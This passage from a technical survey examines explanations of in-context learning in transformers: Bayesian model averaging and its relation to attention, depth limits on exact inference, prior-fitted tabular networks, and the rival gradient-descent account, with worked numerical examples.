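The largest step size at which the solver converges is inversely proportional to the number of examples. If the dataset in the worked example had ten examples at the same input instead of one, the step size of 0.5 would be too large, and each layer would multiply the error by about four. Dividing the attention scores by their sum, as ordinary transformers do, would make each layer halve the error instead. The same pattern appeared in the experiments. Among networks trained on 64 to 128 examples, those without this division failed outside that range, while those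 with it remained stable from 40 to 200.

Dividing by the sum removes only part of the difficulty, because the equations also become harder to solve as the number of examples grows. Kang and colleagues prove that, for a common smooth covariance function, a number of layers proportional to the number of examples is enough. In their tests on up to 1,024 examples, networks did better when they were deeper or trained on a wider range of dataset sizes, but each network's error still grew with dataset size.

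This proportion cannot hold in general for practical models, since TabPFN-3 handles a million rows with 24 layers. Kang and colleagues claim it only for their simplified setting. Depth may matter even less than this comparison suggests. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that a variant of TabPFN-3, which apparently alters half of the 24 layers, scored within 0.003 of the full model on all eight medical datasets.

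*Universal priors* accounts for long inputs differently, by treating the transformer as computing an α-posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power α before it is combined with the prior. With α at 0.2, for example, 10,000 examples would carry the weight of 2,000. Such a network still learns from additional data, but its uncertainty differs from what Bayes' theorem prescribes.

### A prior that leaves out the true task

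Like the two-coin predictor, a prior-fitted network cannot learn the true task from any amount of data if its prior excludes that task. Reuter and colleagues found that their method still performed well when the training and test distributions differed slightly, but got steadily worse as the difference grew.

A simple prior generates all rows of a table in the same way, so it doesn't match tables in which the test rows come from a new hospital or a later year. Earlier tabular models did worse than tuned conventional ones on such data. For TabPFN-3.5, Prior Labs changed the generator so that some simulated tables have test rows from a group absent from the training rows. Accuracy on grouped data rose, but the new version also had a larger network and a different encoding of the cells. Conventional neural networks, tuned and combined, still lead on grouped, time-ordered and very large datasets,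 though TabPFN-3.5 matches them on tables of up to 100,000 rows.

Some developers widen the prior in other ways. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes Mitra, whose prior mixes causal models with collections of decision trees, and other models that train on real tables. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), one version of TabPFN trains on real tables after the synthetic ones. Real tables may make the prior more realistic, but then no one can write the prior down or draw unlimited new tasks from it.

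### How language models differ

The argument that next-token training leads to Bayesian prediction has two premises: the data are a mixture over latent tasks, and the prompt resembles the training data. The first is true of a prior-fitted network by construction. The second is easier to satisfy for such a network than for a language model, because every training dataset has the same format as the ones the network will be given later. It is still uncertain how close training gets to the minimum of the loss and, for real data, whether the prior covers the task. For a language model, the two premises are uncertain as well.

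*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) also describes few-shot learning in language models as amortized Bayesian inference. The derivation assumes that model capacity and pretraining data are unlimited and that the order of the examples carries no information. Real language models do respond to the order of their examples, which Fan treats as a deviation from the ideal predictor rather than as evidence against the framework. Prior-fitted networks avoid much of this problem because their designers removed position information.

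The larger difference is that nobody chose a language model's prior. It comes from the text that people happened to write and developers happened to collect. Developers can alter the prior by adding or removing documents, but they cannot calculate how probable it makes any particular task.

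## Bayesian model averaging in the attention mechanism

The theorems behind Bayesian prediction apply to any architecture, so they don't explain why transformers in particular should be good at it. Zhang and colleagues proposed an explanation by describing in-context learning as Bayesian model averaging and deriving a formula for the average that closely resembles attention.

### Averaging over tasks or choosing one

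Bayesian model averaging combines the tasks' predictions, weighting each by its task's posterior probability, to give the posterior predictive distribution. The alternative is to use only the most probable task's prediction.

Averaging over tasks and choosing the most probable task can give opposite answers. Suppose three tasks remain plausible after a few examples, with posterior probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The most probable task predicts "yes" and the other two predict "no". Choosing the most probable task gives "yes", while averaging gives "no" a probability of 0.6. Once a single task has nearly all the posterior probability, the two methods agree, so they can be distinguished only on short or ambiguous prompts.

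### The regret bound

Zhang and colleagues measure the cost of not knowing the task by regret, a quantity from the theory of online learning. A predictor receives examples one at a time and predicts each answer $r_i$ before seeing it. Its regret after $t$ examples is its average log loss minus that of the single task that turns out to fit all the answers best:

$$\text{regret}_t=\frac1t\left[\max_z\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(r_i\mid z,\text{prompt}_i)-\sum_{i=1}^{t}\ln p(r_i\mid \text{prompt}_i)\right]$$

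Here $z$ is a task and $\text{prompt}_i$ is everything before the $i$-th answer. The bound follows from the fact that a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The probability that the averaging predictor gives to the whole list of answers is a sum over tasks, so for any task $z^*$,

$$p(r_1,\dots,r_t)=\sum_z p(z)\,p(r_1,\dots,r_t\mid z)\;\ge\;p(z^*)\,p(r_1,\dots,r_t\mid z^*)$$

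Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ shows that the predictor's average loss exceeds that of $z^*$ by at most

$$\frac{1}{t}\ln\frac{1}{p(z^*)}$$

With 1,024 equally likely tasks, the total regret never exceeds $\ln 1024 \approx 6.93$ nats, or 10 bits, which is the information needed to identify one task. The average regret per example is therefore at most about 0.069 nats after 100 examples and 0.007 nats after 1,000.

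The bound by Jeon and colleagues has the same form but holds on average over tasks drawn from the prior, while the bound by Zhang and colleagues holds for every possible list of answers. Neither limits how much of the total loss can fall on a single example. If all 1,024 tasks agree on the first 99 answers and each predicts a different 100th, the averaging predictor gives the right 100th answer a probability of 1/1,024, and the whole loss of 6.93 nats falls on that example.

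For a network that has not fitted its training distribution exactly, Zhang and colleagues add to their bound a term for pretraining error, multiplied by a factor $\kappa$. This factor is the largest ratio, over all prompts, of a prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in the training text. If lists of worked examples are a million times rarer in training than in use, $\kappa$ is at least a million, and the bound is useless unless the pretraining error is tiny. They also show that part of this error falls exponentially with the fourth root of the number of layers, so doubling the exponent takes 16 times as many layers.

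### From the posterior mean to attention weights

For the link to attention, Zhang and colleagues assume that a network turns the input of each example into a key $k_i$ and the answer into a value $v_i$. A task is a matrix $z$ that maps features of the key to the value:

$$v_i=z\,\phi(k_i)+\text{noise}$$

The function $\phi$ produces the features. The noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and each entry of $z$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$. This is the earlier linear regression with features in place of raw inputs, so the posterior mean again comes from ridge regression. With a single feature, the predicted value for a query $q$ is the estimated slope times $\phi(q)$:

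$$\hat v(q)=\sum_i\frac{\phi(q)\,\phi(k_i)}{\sum_j\phi(k_j)^2+\sigma^2/\tau^2}\;v_i$$

The prediction is a weighted sum of the values, and each weight is proportional to the product of a query feature and a key feature. With many features, the product becomes a kernel $K(q,k_i)=\phi(q)\cdot\phi(k_i)$, which measures how similar the query is to a key, and the denominator becomes a matrix:

$$\hat v(q)=\sum_i w_i v_i,\qquad w=\left(G+\frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}I\right)^{-1}g$$

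This is again the posterior mean of a Gaussian process, where the vector $g$ contains the similarities between the query and each key, and the matrix $G$ contains the similarities among the keys. Zhang and colleagues write the penalty as $\lambda$, the symbol they also use for the prior variance, but Bayes' theorem gives a penalty equal to the ratio of the noise variance to the prior variance.

Softmax attention, the standard kind, uses the weights

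$$a_i=\frac{e^{q\cdot k_i}}{\sum_j e^{q\cdot k_j}}$$

If the query and keys have length 1, then $\|q-k_i\|^2=2-2\,q\cdot k_i$. The Gaussian kernel $e^{-\|q-k_i\|^2/2}$ is then $e^{q\cdot k_i}$ times a constant, and the constant cancels:

$$a_i=\frac{K(q,k_i)}{\sum_j K(q,k_j)}$$

Both formulas therefore start from the same similarities, but softmax normalises them by their sum, while the Bayesian formula also accounts for how similar the examples are to one another.

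A small case shows how much this matters. Place two keys on a circle of radius 1, at 60 degrees on either side of the query, with values 1 and 0 and a penalty of 0.25. Then repeat the example whose value is 1:

| Copies of the example with value 1 | Softmax prediction | Bayesian prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.52 |

Repeated measurements at one key determine the value there but add little information about the value at the query, which is some distance away. The Bayesian weights account for this, whereas softmax counts each copy as new evidence about the value at the query.

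The derivation also does not distinguish averaging over tasks from selecting the most probable one. The posterior over $z$ peaks at its mean, so the most probable task predicts the same value as the average over all tasks. The two methods differ here only in the uncertainty of their predictions.

### The limit of infinitely many examples

Zhang and colleagues prove that the two formulas agree, up to a constant factor, as the number of examples goes to infinity. They assume that queries, keys and values have length 1, that the kernel is Gaussian, and that the key–value pairs are independent draws from one distribution, though a value may depend on its own key. Intuitively, both formulas estimate the average value of examples whose key equals the query.

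The proof also assumes that the penalty grows as the ¾ power of the number of examples, reaching 1,000 at 10,000 examples, whereas a fixed prior and noise level imply a constant penalty. It further assumes that the softmax average converges to the true average at the query. This generally fails for a kernel of fixed width, because the softmax average always includes keys some distance away.

Suppose the keys are spread evenly around a circle and each value is the point at the same angle as its key. With unlimited examples, the Bayesian formula recovers the value exactly, while softmax gives a vector in the right direction with 0.45 of the right length. If each value is instead the point at twice the key's angle, softmax gives only 0.11 of the right length, so no single constant can correct the length for both tasks. The formulas would agree if the kernel narrowed as examples accumulated,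 but a layer with frozen weights does not narrow its kernel by itself.

Even a rigorous proof of the limit would show only that one attention layer can approximate the posterior mean for one convenient prior, given suitable keys and values. It would not show that pretraining produces such keys and values, or that the result extends to language models with dozens of layers.

A posterior mean also does not determine the prediction of the next token. If the values for "low", "medium" and "high" are −1, 0 and 1, an even split between "low" and "high" has the same mean as certainty about "medium". Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, accordingly splits the excess log loss into a part due to information that the network's internal representation has lost and a part due to a final layer that misuses the information still there.

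Chedid also discusses a different Bayesian reading of attention, in which the hypotheses are positions in the prompt. Suppose the query is a noisy copy of the key at an unknown position, with Gaussian noise, keys of equal norm and all positions equally likely beforehand. With suitable scaling, the softmax weights are then exactly the posterior over positions, for a prompt of any length. This is a posterior over where the relevant information is, rather than over tasks.

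### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Young (2026), in *Characterizing the Representational Capacity of Neural Processes*, proves that a single step of attention from the query to the examples cannot in general represent the posterior mean of a Gaussian process exactly. Two noiseless examples are enough to see why. If each key has similarity 1 to itself, the correct weight on the first value is

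$$w_1=\frac{K(q,k_1)-K(q,k_2)\,K(k_1,k_2)}{1-K(k_1,k_2)^2}$$

This depends on $K(k_1,k_2)$, the similarity between the two examples. Attention from the query scores each example separately, so it does not use this similarity.

Layers in which the examples attend to one another can supply it. Kang and colleagues built such a network by hand, with each layer performing one step of an iterative solver. Young shows that the number of layers this approach needs for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $\sqrt{c}\,\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $c$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $G$. When some examples nearly duplicate others, $c$ is large, and raising it from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the required depth by ten. This is a worst-case result for networks without feed-forward layers between the attention layers, so a 24-layer network may still do well on typical data.

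One layer is enough for some problems. In *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?*, Raj and Reddy (2026) study linear attention, which uses the raw scores as weights without a softmax. Their setting is linear regression with very many examples and uncorrelated inputs, where the similarities among examples average out and no matrix needs inverting. They fix the total number of measurements the layers can take of the task and ask whether spreading them over several layers helps. With a Gaussian prior it doesn't, because the uncertainty left after a measurement doesn't depend on the result, so a network can choose all its measurements in advance.

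Depth helps when the prior has a tree structure. Each branching point is one coordinate of the weight vector, and a task uses only the coordinates on the path from the root to one leaf. With five levels of branching, a task uses five of the 31 coordinates. A deep network can measure the first coordinate, infer which branch the task is on, and then measure the next coordinate on that branch, while a one-layer network has to choose all its measurements at once. Trained networks matched these predictions. Raj and Reddy intervened on the keys and confirmed that a summary of the task in the middle layers controls what later layers extract from the examples.

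Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, prove lower bounds on the error of attention with a fixed number of layers. Their setting is again linear regression with a Gaussian prior, but the network predicts at every one of $T$ steps. "Regret" here means the total squared error in excess of the Bayes-optimal predictor's. Zhang and colleagues instead average log loss and compare with the best single task. The difficulty depends on where the input that belongs to each answer is:

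| Location of the input | Attention layers | Total excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Beside its answer | One linear layer with the best window | Grows as √T |
| A fixed, short distance back | One linear layer | At least proportional to T |
| A fixed, short distance back | Two linear layers | Grows as √T |
| Wherever the same key last occurred | Any fixed number of linear layers | At least proportional to T |
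| Wherever the same key last occurred | Two softmax layers | At most of order √T |

Total error proportional to $T$ means that the average excess error never falls to zero, however long the prompt. In the linear-attention cases where this happens, neither a wider network nor a longer context window helps. The fourth row holds roughly because a fixed number of linear layers computes a polynomial of fixed degree, which cannot sharply pick out one key among many closely packed ones. Softmax can, because it exaggerates differences between scores.

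In the first row, with one weight and with the prior, inputs and noise all having variance 1, the best window for 10,000 steps is only about 300 examples. The total excess error is then about 200, or 0.02 per prediction. A single linear layer multiplies its sum by the same number at every step, so a number that suits 10,000 examples makes the estimate far too small when only ten have arrived. Normalisation removes this restriction. But for inputs a fixed distance back, attention of any fixed depth, with or without softmax, still needs a window that grows at least as fast as √T to keep the total excess error to order √T.

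These theorems concern what a network can achieve with some choice of weights, not what training finds, and they leave out feed-forward layers. Arda and colleagues therefore trained ordinary two-layer transformers on a related prediction task in which the network had to find inputs by their keys. The networks with softmax came much closer to the Bayesian predictor than those without it, which stayed far from it even though they had feed-forward layers.

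### Posteriors inside trained networks

*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* recovered state probabilities with a linear projection, which might have worked only because next-token predictions already contain those probabilities. To rule this out, the paper used a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the two differ. An ideal observer of this process can be in 36 distinct belief states, many of which imply the same next-token prediction. A network that kept only next-token predictions would merge those states.

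Distances between the trained network's internal representations tracked distances between the true beliefs (R² of 0.95) much more closely than distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The distinction is useful because beliefs that give the same prediction for the next token can give different predictions for later ones. The whole posterior appeared only when the researchers combined the activations of all layers. They studied processes with three to five hidden states and at most three symbols, and did not test how the network updates its beliefs.

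Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, examined how a one-layer transformer trained on a process with three hidden states updates its beliefs about those states. Bayesian updating goes through the tokens in order, but attention processes them in parallel. The researchers found that attention starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds a correction for each token, as if no other token were present. The feed-forward layer then transforms the sum into something close to the true posterior.

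Suppose the hidden state never changes, all three states start equally likely, and each token alone would raise the probability of state A from 0.33 to 0.60. After three such tokens, the true posterior for A is 0.93. Adding three increases of 0.27 to the initial 0.33 gives 1.13, which is not a valid probability, so a further non-linear step has to correct it.

This description also predicted the attention weights. If the process moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, a token's influence is multiplied by $1-3x$ with each step. With $x$ at 0.15 the factor is 0.55, and the measured weights decayed at about that rate. When $x$ is above one third, the factor is negative, so a token's influence should alternate in sign. Softmax weights are never negative, so one attention head (one independent set of queries, keys and values) cannot do this. Networks with one head did worse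 in this case, and adding a second head fixed the problem.

Agarwal and colleagues tested larger networks, with about 2.7 million weights, on two tasks with exactly known posteriors. In one, each prompt reveals a random one-to-one pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs, one pair at a time. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ pairings, so the network cannot memorise them. After ten pairs, the Bayesian prediction for a new input is uniform over the ten unused outputs, which has an entropy of 3.32 bits. On average, the entropy of the transformer's predictions differed from the exact value by 0.003 bits. This is Bayesian model averaging over an enormous set of tasks, but it reduces to spreading the probability evenly over the unused outputs. An LSTM did nearly as well, with an error of 0.009 bits, so this task does not require attention.

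The other task is to track a hidden Markov model with five states. The prompt begins with a description of the model, so the uncertainty is about the current state and not about which model generated the data. The researchers trained on sequences of 20 steps and tested on longer ones, with and without attention in the top two layers:

| Steps | Error with all attention (bits) | Error without attention in the top two layers (bits) |
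|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00008 | 0.0016 |
| 30 | 0.013 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.029 | 1.79 |

The smooth growth in the full network's error suggests that it learned a general updating rule, not one tied to the training length. But in the paper's comparison of architectures, another transformer of about the same size had an error of 0.049 bits at the training length, about 650 times the full network's. Near-exact inference evidently depends on the details of the network and its training.

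Agarwal and colleagues also looked inside the networks. In the pairing task, removing any one layer raised the error more than tenfold. In deeper layers, queries aligned more closely with the keys of options that were still possible. To find where the numerical computation happens, they trained a linear readout of the posterior's entropy and compared its accuracy before and after each component. Feed-forward layers accounted for most of the improvement, so they concluded that attention mainly routes information while feed-forward layers do most of the updating. The results of Piotrowski and colleagues suggest the same, and neither set of results fits well with the idea that the attention formula performs the averaging by itself.

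*Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025), a later paper in the same series, summarises two further findings from these small networks. Attention weights were within about 0.05 bits of the exact posterior, and the value vectors in the last layer lay along a curve ordered by the entropy of the prediction. For the pairing task, this ordering is weak evidence of a posterior, because the entropy for a new input depends only on how many pairs the prompt has already shown. A network that only counted pairs could produce the same ordering.

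## Gradient descent and Bayesian inference as explanations of the same behaviour

A rival account of in-context learning, which does not use priors or posteriors, holds that the network fits a small model to the examples in the prompt and improves the fit from layer to layer by gradient descent. The small model exists only in the activations, so the network's weights stay frozen. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed this as a general hypothesis about transformers trained to predict the next item in a sequence. Akyürek and colleagues developed the same idea in parallel. After pretraining has set the weights, this separate process of gradient descent would start afresh with every prompt.

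### One attention layer as one gradient step

Take linear regression with a single weight $w$ and $N$ examples. The loss is half the average squared error, and one gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weight to

$$w'=w+\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i(y_i-wx_i)\,x_i$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input $x_q$ after one step is

$$w'x_q=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i(x_q\,x_i)\,y_i$$

This is also the formula for an attention layer without softmax. The new input is the query, the example inputs are the keys, the labels are the values, and $\eta/N$ is a constant multiplier. von Oswald and colleagues wrote down matrices that make a layer compute exactly this, for any number of weights.

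The two examples used earlier have an output of 1.5 at input 1 and an output of 2 at input 2. For a new input of 3, their attention scores are 3 × 1 = 3 and 3 × 2 = 6, so the weighted sum of the labels is 3 × 1.5 + 6 × 2 = 16.5. Multiplying by the learning rate divided by the number of examples, 0.2/2, gives a prediction of 1.65. One step of gradient descent gives the same prediction, since it moves the slope from 0 to 0.55, and 0.55 × 3 = 1.65.

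A further step needs the errors that remain after the first. The layer supplies them by updating the examples as well as the prediction. It subtracts from each label the part that the new slope explains, so 1.5 becomes 0.95 and 2 becomes 0.90. The next layer repeats the operation on these remainders and adds 0.825 to the prediction. No layer has to store the slope itself. The table continues the calculation, and its last column adds the ridge penalty that is Bayes-optimal when the prior variance and the noise variance are both 1:

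| Gradient steps | Prediction, no penalty | Prediction, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 2.48 | 2.31 |
| 3 | 2.89 | 2.57 |
| 4 | 3.09 | 2.68 |
| Limit | 3.30 | 2.75 |

Akyürek and colleagues built a network that performs gradient descent with the ridge penalty, processing one example at a time and using several layers for each step. They also built one that calculates the ridge solution directly by updating an inverse matrix as each example arrives. Its internal vectors must grow with the square of the number of weights, whereas those for gradient descent grow only in proportion to it. More recent constructions solve simple linear regression without iteration. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) uses linear attention to approximate the exact least-squares formula, and *In-context learning of solution to simple linear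 regression task* (2026) does the exact calculation with masked linear attention. A transformer can therefore reach the same prediction in several ways, but a proof that suitable weights exist is not evidence that training finds them. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to the gradient-descent constructions.

### What trained networks do

von Oswald and colleagues answered the objection for the simplest case. They trained a single layer of linear attention on noiseless regression with ten inputs and ten examples, drawing a new task for every prompt, and compared it with one gradient step at the best learning rate. The two had the same loss. After a correction for scale, the trained weights nearly coincided with the hand-built ones, and a network with the average of the two sets of weights did equally well. When the inputs came from a wider range than in training, the layer and the gradient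 step got worse together. Applying the trained layer repeatedly, with some damping, lowered the loss just as repeated gradient steps did.

This match also has a theoretical reason. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that a one-layer linear transformer has the lowest pretraining loss on linear regression data when it performs one gradient step. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) also studies what training finds, rather than what a transformer can express. According to the summary in *Context Collapse* (2026), the optimum is a preconditioned step, which rescales the input directions before moving. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that when training inputs usually vary more in some directions than in others, a rule that corrects for the difference converges much faster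 on typical prompts, so the algorithm depends on the training distribution.

Deeper networks, with two or five layers, had lower losses than the same number of plain gradient descent steps, and von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant they call GD++. Between steps, GD++ multiplies the inputs by $I-\gamma XX^\top$, where $X$ has the example inputs as columns. If the summed squares of the inputs are 4 in one direction and 1 in another, setting $\gamma$ to 0.1 changes them to 1.44 and 0.81. The more even values let the next step make progress in both directions at once. A two-layer network that used the same weights twice matched GD++ almost perfectly. Matching the five-layer network required fitting a separate learning rate and $\gamma$ for each layer, ten numbers in all, which makes the agreement less impressive. The match was also worse with softmax attention.

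The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Fu and colleagues that favours Newton's method, which uses the curvature of the loss. Their transformers converged at its rate, which is exponentially faster than that of gradient descent. GD++ also corrects for curvature, so it is closer to Newton's method than its name suggests. Both descriptions imply that plain gradient descent fits only the shallowest networks.

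### Function and algorithm

The Bayesian account describes which function a network computes from prompt to prediction, while the optimisation account describes the steps by which it computes that function. Akyürek and colleagues take this distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr. For linear tasks with Gaussian weights and noise, ridge regression is the Bayes-optimal predictor, and gradient descent on the ridge objective converges to it. The network in the last column of the table is therefore doing both Bayesian inference and gradient descent.

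Each account supplies something the other lacks. The Bayesian theorems hold for any architecture, but they don't explain how a network with a fixed number of layers could carry out the inference. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) raises this objection against Xie and colleagues. *Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) answers it for Gaussian linear tasks by constructing a network with $L+1$ layers that approximates $L$ gradient steps, with total error that grows only in proportion to $L$. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the Bayes-optimal loss, the network needs a number of layers proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$. The construction replaces softmax with a simpler function. Conversely, gradient descent needs a learning rate, a penalty and a starting point, and the prior determines which values are best.

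The combination also explains why a one-layer network learns a gradient step. Since training with squared loss rewards closeness to the Bayesian prediction, the best one-layer network is the one that comes closest to ridge regression on average. In the one-weight case with prior variance 1, ridge regression multiplies $\sum x_iy_i$ by $1/(\sum x_i^2+\sigma^2)$, which depends on the inputs in the prompt. A linear attention layer has to use one multiplier for every prompt of $n$ examples. If the inputs are standard Gaussian, the best choice is

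$$\frac{1}{n+2+\sigma^2}$$

With two examples and a noise variance of 1, the layer always multiplies the sum of the input-output products by 0.20. Ridge regression multiplies it by 0.17 if the inputs are 1 and 2, and by 0.67 if both inputs are 0.5. The gradient step is the best approximation to Bayesian inference that one such layer can make, but it can be poor on unusual prompts.

Looking inside trained networks has not yet shown which algorithm the deeper ones use. Akyürek and colleagues trained small probes to recover intermediate quantities from a regression network's activations. The probes could recover the sum of inputs times labels from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. They did much worse on a control network that did not need to learn in context. But gradient descent and the direct solution both use that sum to compute the weights, so the order in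 which the two quantities appear does not show which algorithm the network uses.

### Where the predictions differ

The Bayesian theorems describe only the best possible prediction. The optimisation account also predicts the errors of a network with too few layers to reach it, since such a network should behave like a solver that stopped early. Stopping early can have the same effect as assuming noise. In the table, three steps without a penalty give 2.89, the same prediction as ridge regression with a penalty of 0.71, even though the calculation doesn't involve noise. This may be why the shallow networks of Akyürek and colleagues resembled ridge regression even on noiseless data.

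If gradient descent on least squares starts from zero and runs for a fixed number of steps, its prediction is proportional to the labels, so doubling every label doubles the prediction. The same is true of GD++. Bayesian predictions under a non-Gaussian prior generally don't scale this way. In the earlier example with slopes of +1 and −1, the Bayes-optimal slope after one example at input 1 with label $y$ is $\tanh(4y)$, so doubling the label from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the slope only from 0.83 to 0.98. The transformers that Panwar and colleagues trained on weights of ±1, and those that Raventós and colleagues trained on short lists of tasks, came close to Bayesian predictors of this kind, which gradient descent on least squares cannot reproduce.

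The optimisation account could still hold if the network descends some other loss, which the hypothesis of von Oswald and colleagues allows. But someone would have to choose that loss to suit the prior, so the explanation would rely on the Bayesian account. Even with the right prior built in, minimising a loss would normally lead to the most probable slope, which here is +1, rather than the average, which is 0.83.

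Bayesian inference measures uncertainty, while gradient descent on the slope does not. Repeating both examples in the prompt 100 times leaves the least-squares slope at 1.10, but should make a Bayesian far more confident. With prior and noise variances of 1, the standard deviation of the true line's value at input 3 falls from 1.2 to 0.13. The prior-fitted networks of Müller and colleagues, trained with log loss, gave nearly exact intervals. An iterative solver can still be part of the mechanism, as in the hand-built network of Kang and colleagues.

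The order of the examples does not affect the result of a gradient step on the whole set, or of Bayesian inference when the examples are independent draws from one task. It does affect the result when gradient descent takes the examples one at a time. With a step of 0.2 per example, starting from zero, the slope ends at 0.86 if the example at input 1 comes first and at 0.94 if it comes second. Sensitivity to order therefore counts equally against full-batch gradient descent and the simplest Bayesian model, and it favours a one-pass method only if the network's errors follow the pattern that method produces.

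### Choosing an algorithm from the prompt

Bai and colleagues studied a problem in which no single penalty is right. Each prompt has one of several noise levels, and the network has to find out which. The Bayes-optimal prediction is a weighted average of ridge regressions, one for each noise level, with weights that depend on the prompt in a complicated way. Their hand-built transformer takes a simpler route, familiar from applied statistics. It sets some of the examples aside, fits a ridge regression with each penalty to the rest, tests the results on the examples it set aside, and averages the ones that do nearly best. They prove that its excess loss over the Bayes-optimal predictor is at most of order

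$$\left(\frac{\ln K}{N}\right)^{1/3}$$

for $K$ noise levels and $N$ examples. Halving this bound takes eight times as many examples.

An ordinary transformer was trained on prompts with a noise standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5, for which the optimal ridge regression penalties differ by a factor of 25. After 20 examples, its error was close to the Bayes-optimal error at both noise levels, and lower overall than ridge regression achieved with any fixed penalty. Transformers trained on one noise level did well only at that level.

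This result goes beyond the claim that transformers run gradient descent, because the network adapts its penalty to the prompt. The Bayesian account already predicts this from the mixture of noise levels in training. The selection mechanism would also predict worse performance than exact Bayesian inference on short prompts, because it sets aside examples that exact inference would use. Low error after 20 examples does not show which method the trained network used.

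Their other mechanism tests the prompt before fitting anything. One attention layer with six heads can check whether every label is 0 or 1. Later layers then perform logistic regression (a standard method for yes-or-no labels) if so, and least squares if not. Here too the network behaves like Bayesian inference with all the probability on one family of tasks, but it doesn't compute a posterior over families.

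### Whether language models behave like gradient descent

All of these networks were trained on regression prompts, whereas language models train on ordinary text. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, argue that we can infer little about language models from networks trained on regression. The claim that some set of weights can simulate gradient descent on one kind of task is much weaker than the claim that ordinary pretraining produces such weights for every task. They also point out that the multiplier $\eta/N$ in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues changes with the number of examples, and that von Oswald and colleagues don't explain how a network would adjust it.

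Some of their other objections are weaker. They calculate that the hand-built key and query matrices would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model the size of Meta's language model LLaMA-7B, whose real matrices are much denser. But rotating a network's internal coordinates fills in the zeros without changing what it computes. They also found that GPT-J's weights kept changing late in training while its in-context accuracy stayed level. Many different weights can implement the same algorithm, so this does not rule out gradient descent either.

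Their experiments compare in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B. The model either received one to eight examples in its prompt, or was fine-tuned on the same examples by gradient descent and then tested without them. Fine-tuning changed either all the weights or the value matrix of one layer. Prompting gave higher accuracy on most of the four classification datasets. Fine-tuning reached 36% to 49% accuracy with eight examples and needed 512 to reach 65% to 75%. In-context predictions also varied more with the order of the examples than the predictions of models fine-tuned one example at a time.

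The accuracy gap between prompting and fine-tuning is good evidence against Dai and colleagues' strong claim that in-context learning amounts to implicit fine-tuning. A model that already learned a task in pretraining needs only enough evidence to recognise it, as Shen and colleagues suggest. Their comparison of output probabilities is less convincing. The ten most probable tokens differed a great deal between prompting and fine-tuning, but they also differed between most pairs of fine-tuned models, so the difference is weak evidence that prompting doesn't work by gradient descent.

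The experiments also do not exclude a small inner model somewhere in the network. Shen and colleagues say that they could not search every subset of weights, and an inner model in the activations need not correspond to any such subset. Zhou and colleagues report that Deutch and colleagues corrected problems in the measures and baselines of Dai and colleagues, and also found only a weak relation between in-context learning and gradient descent. For language models, the evidence is against the simplest version of the optimisation account, and no precise version has replaced it. Sensitivity to the order of examples remains a problem for the Bayesian account as well.

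### One formula for prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fan attempts a wider unification, which also covers supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the training of a model towards outputs that earn a high reward. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. With reward $r(y)$ for output $y$, penalty strength $\beta$ and reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best distribution is

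$$q(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' theorem, with the reference model as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the likelihood. If the reference model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.3, a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and any other earns 0, then with $\beta$ at 0.5 the probability of the correct answer rises to 0.76. On Fan's account, reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both fit a network's weights to a target distribution, while few-shot prompting approximates the posterior predictive distribution in the activations. Gradient descent in the forward pass is then one way of carrying out the approximation.

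The formula alone rules out very little, because setting $r(y)=\beta\ln\left(q(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\right)$ turns any target distribution that the reference model covers into a "posterior" of this kind. The word "posterior" also means different things in few-shot prompting and reinforcement learning. In few-shot prompting, the hypotheses are tasks and the evidence is the examples, while in reinforcement learning the hypotheses are outputs and the evidence is a reward that someone designed.

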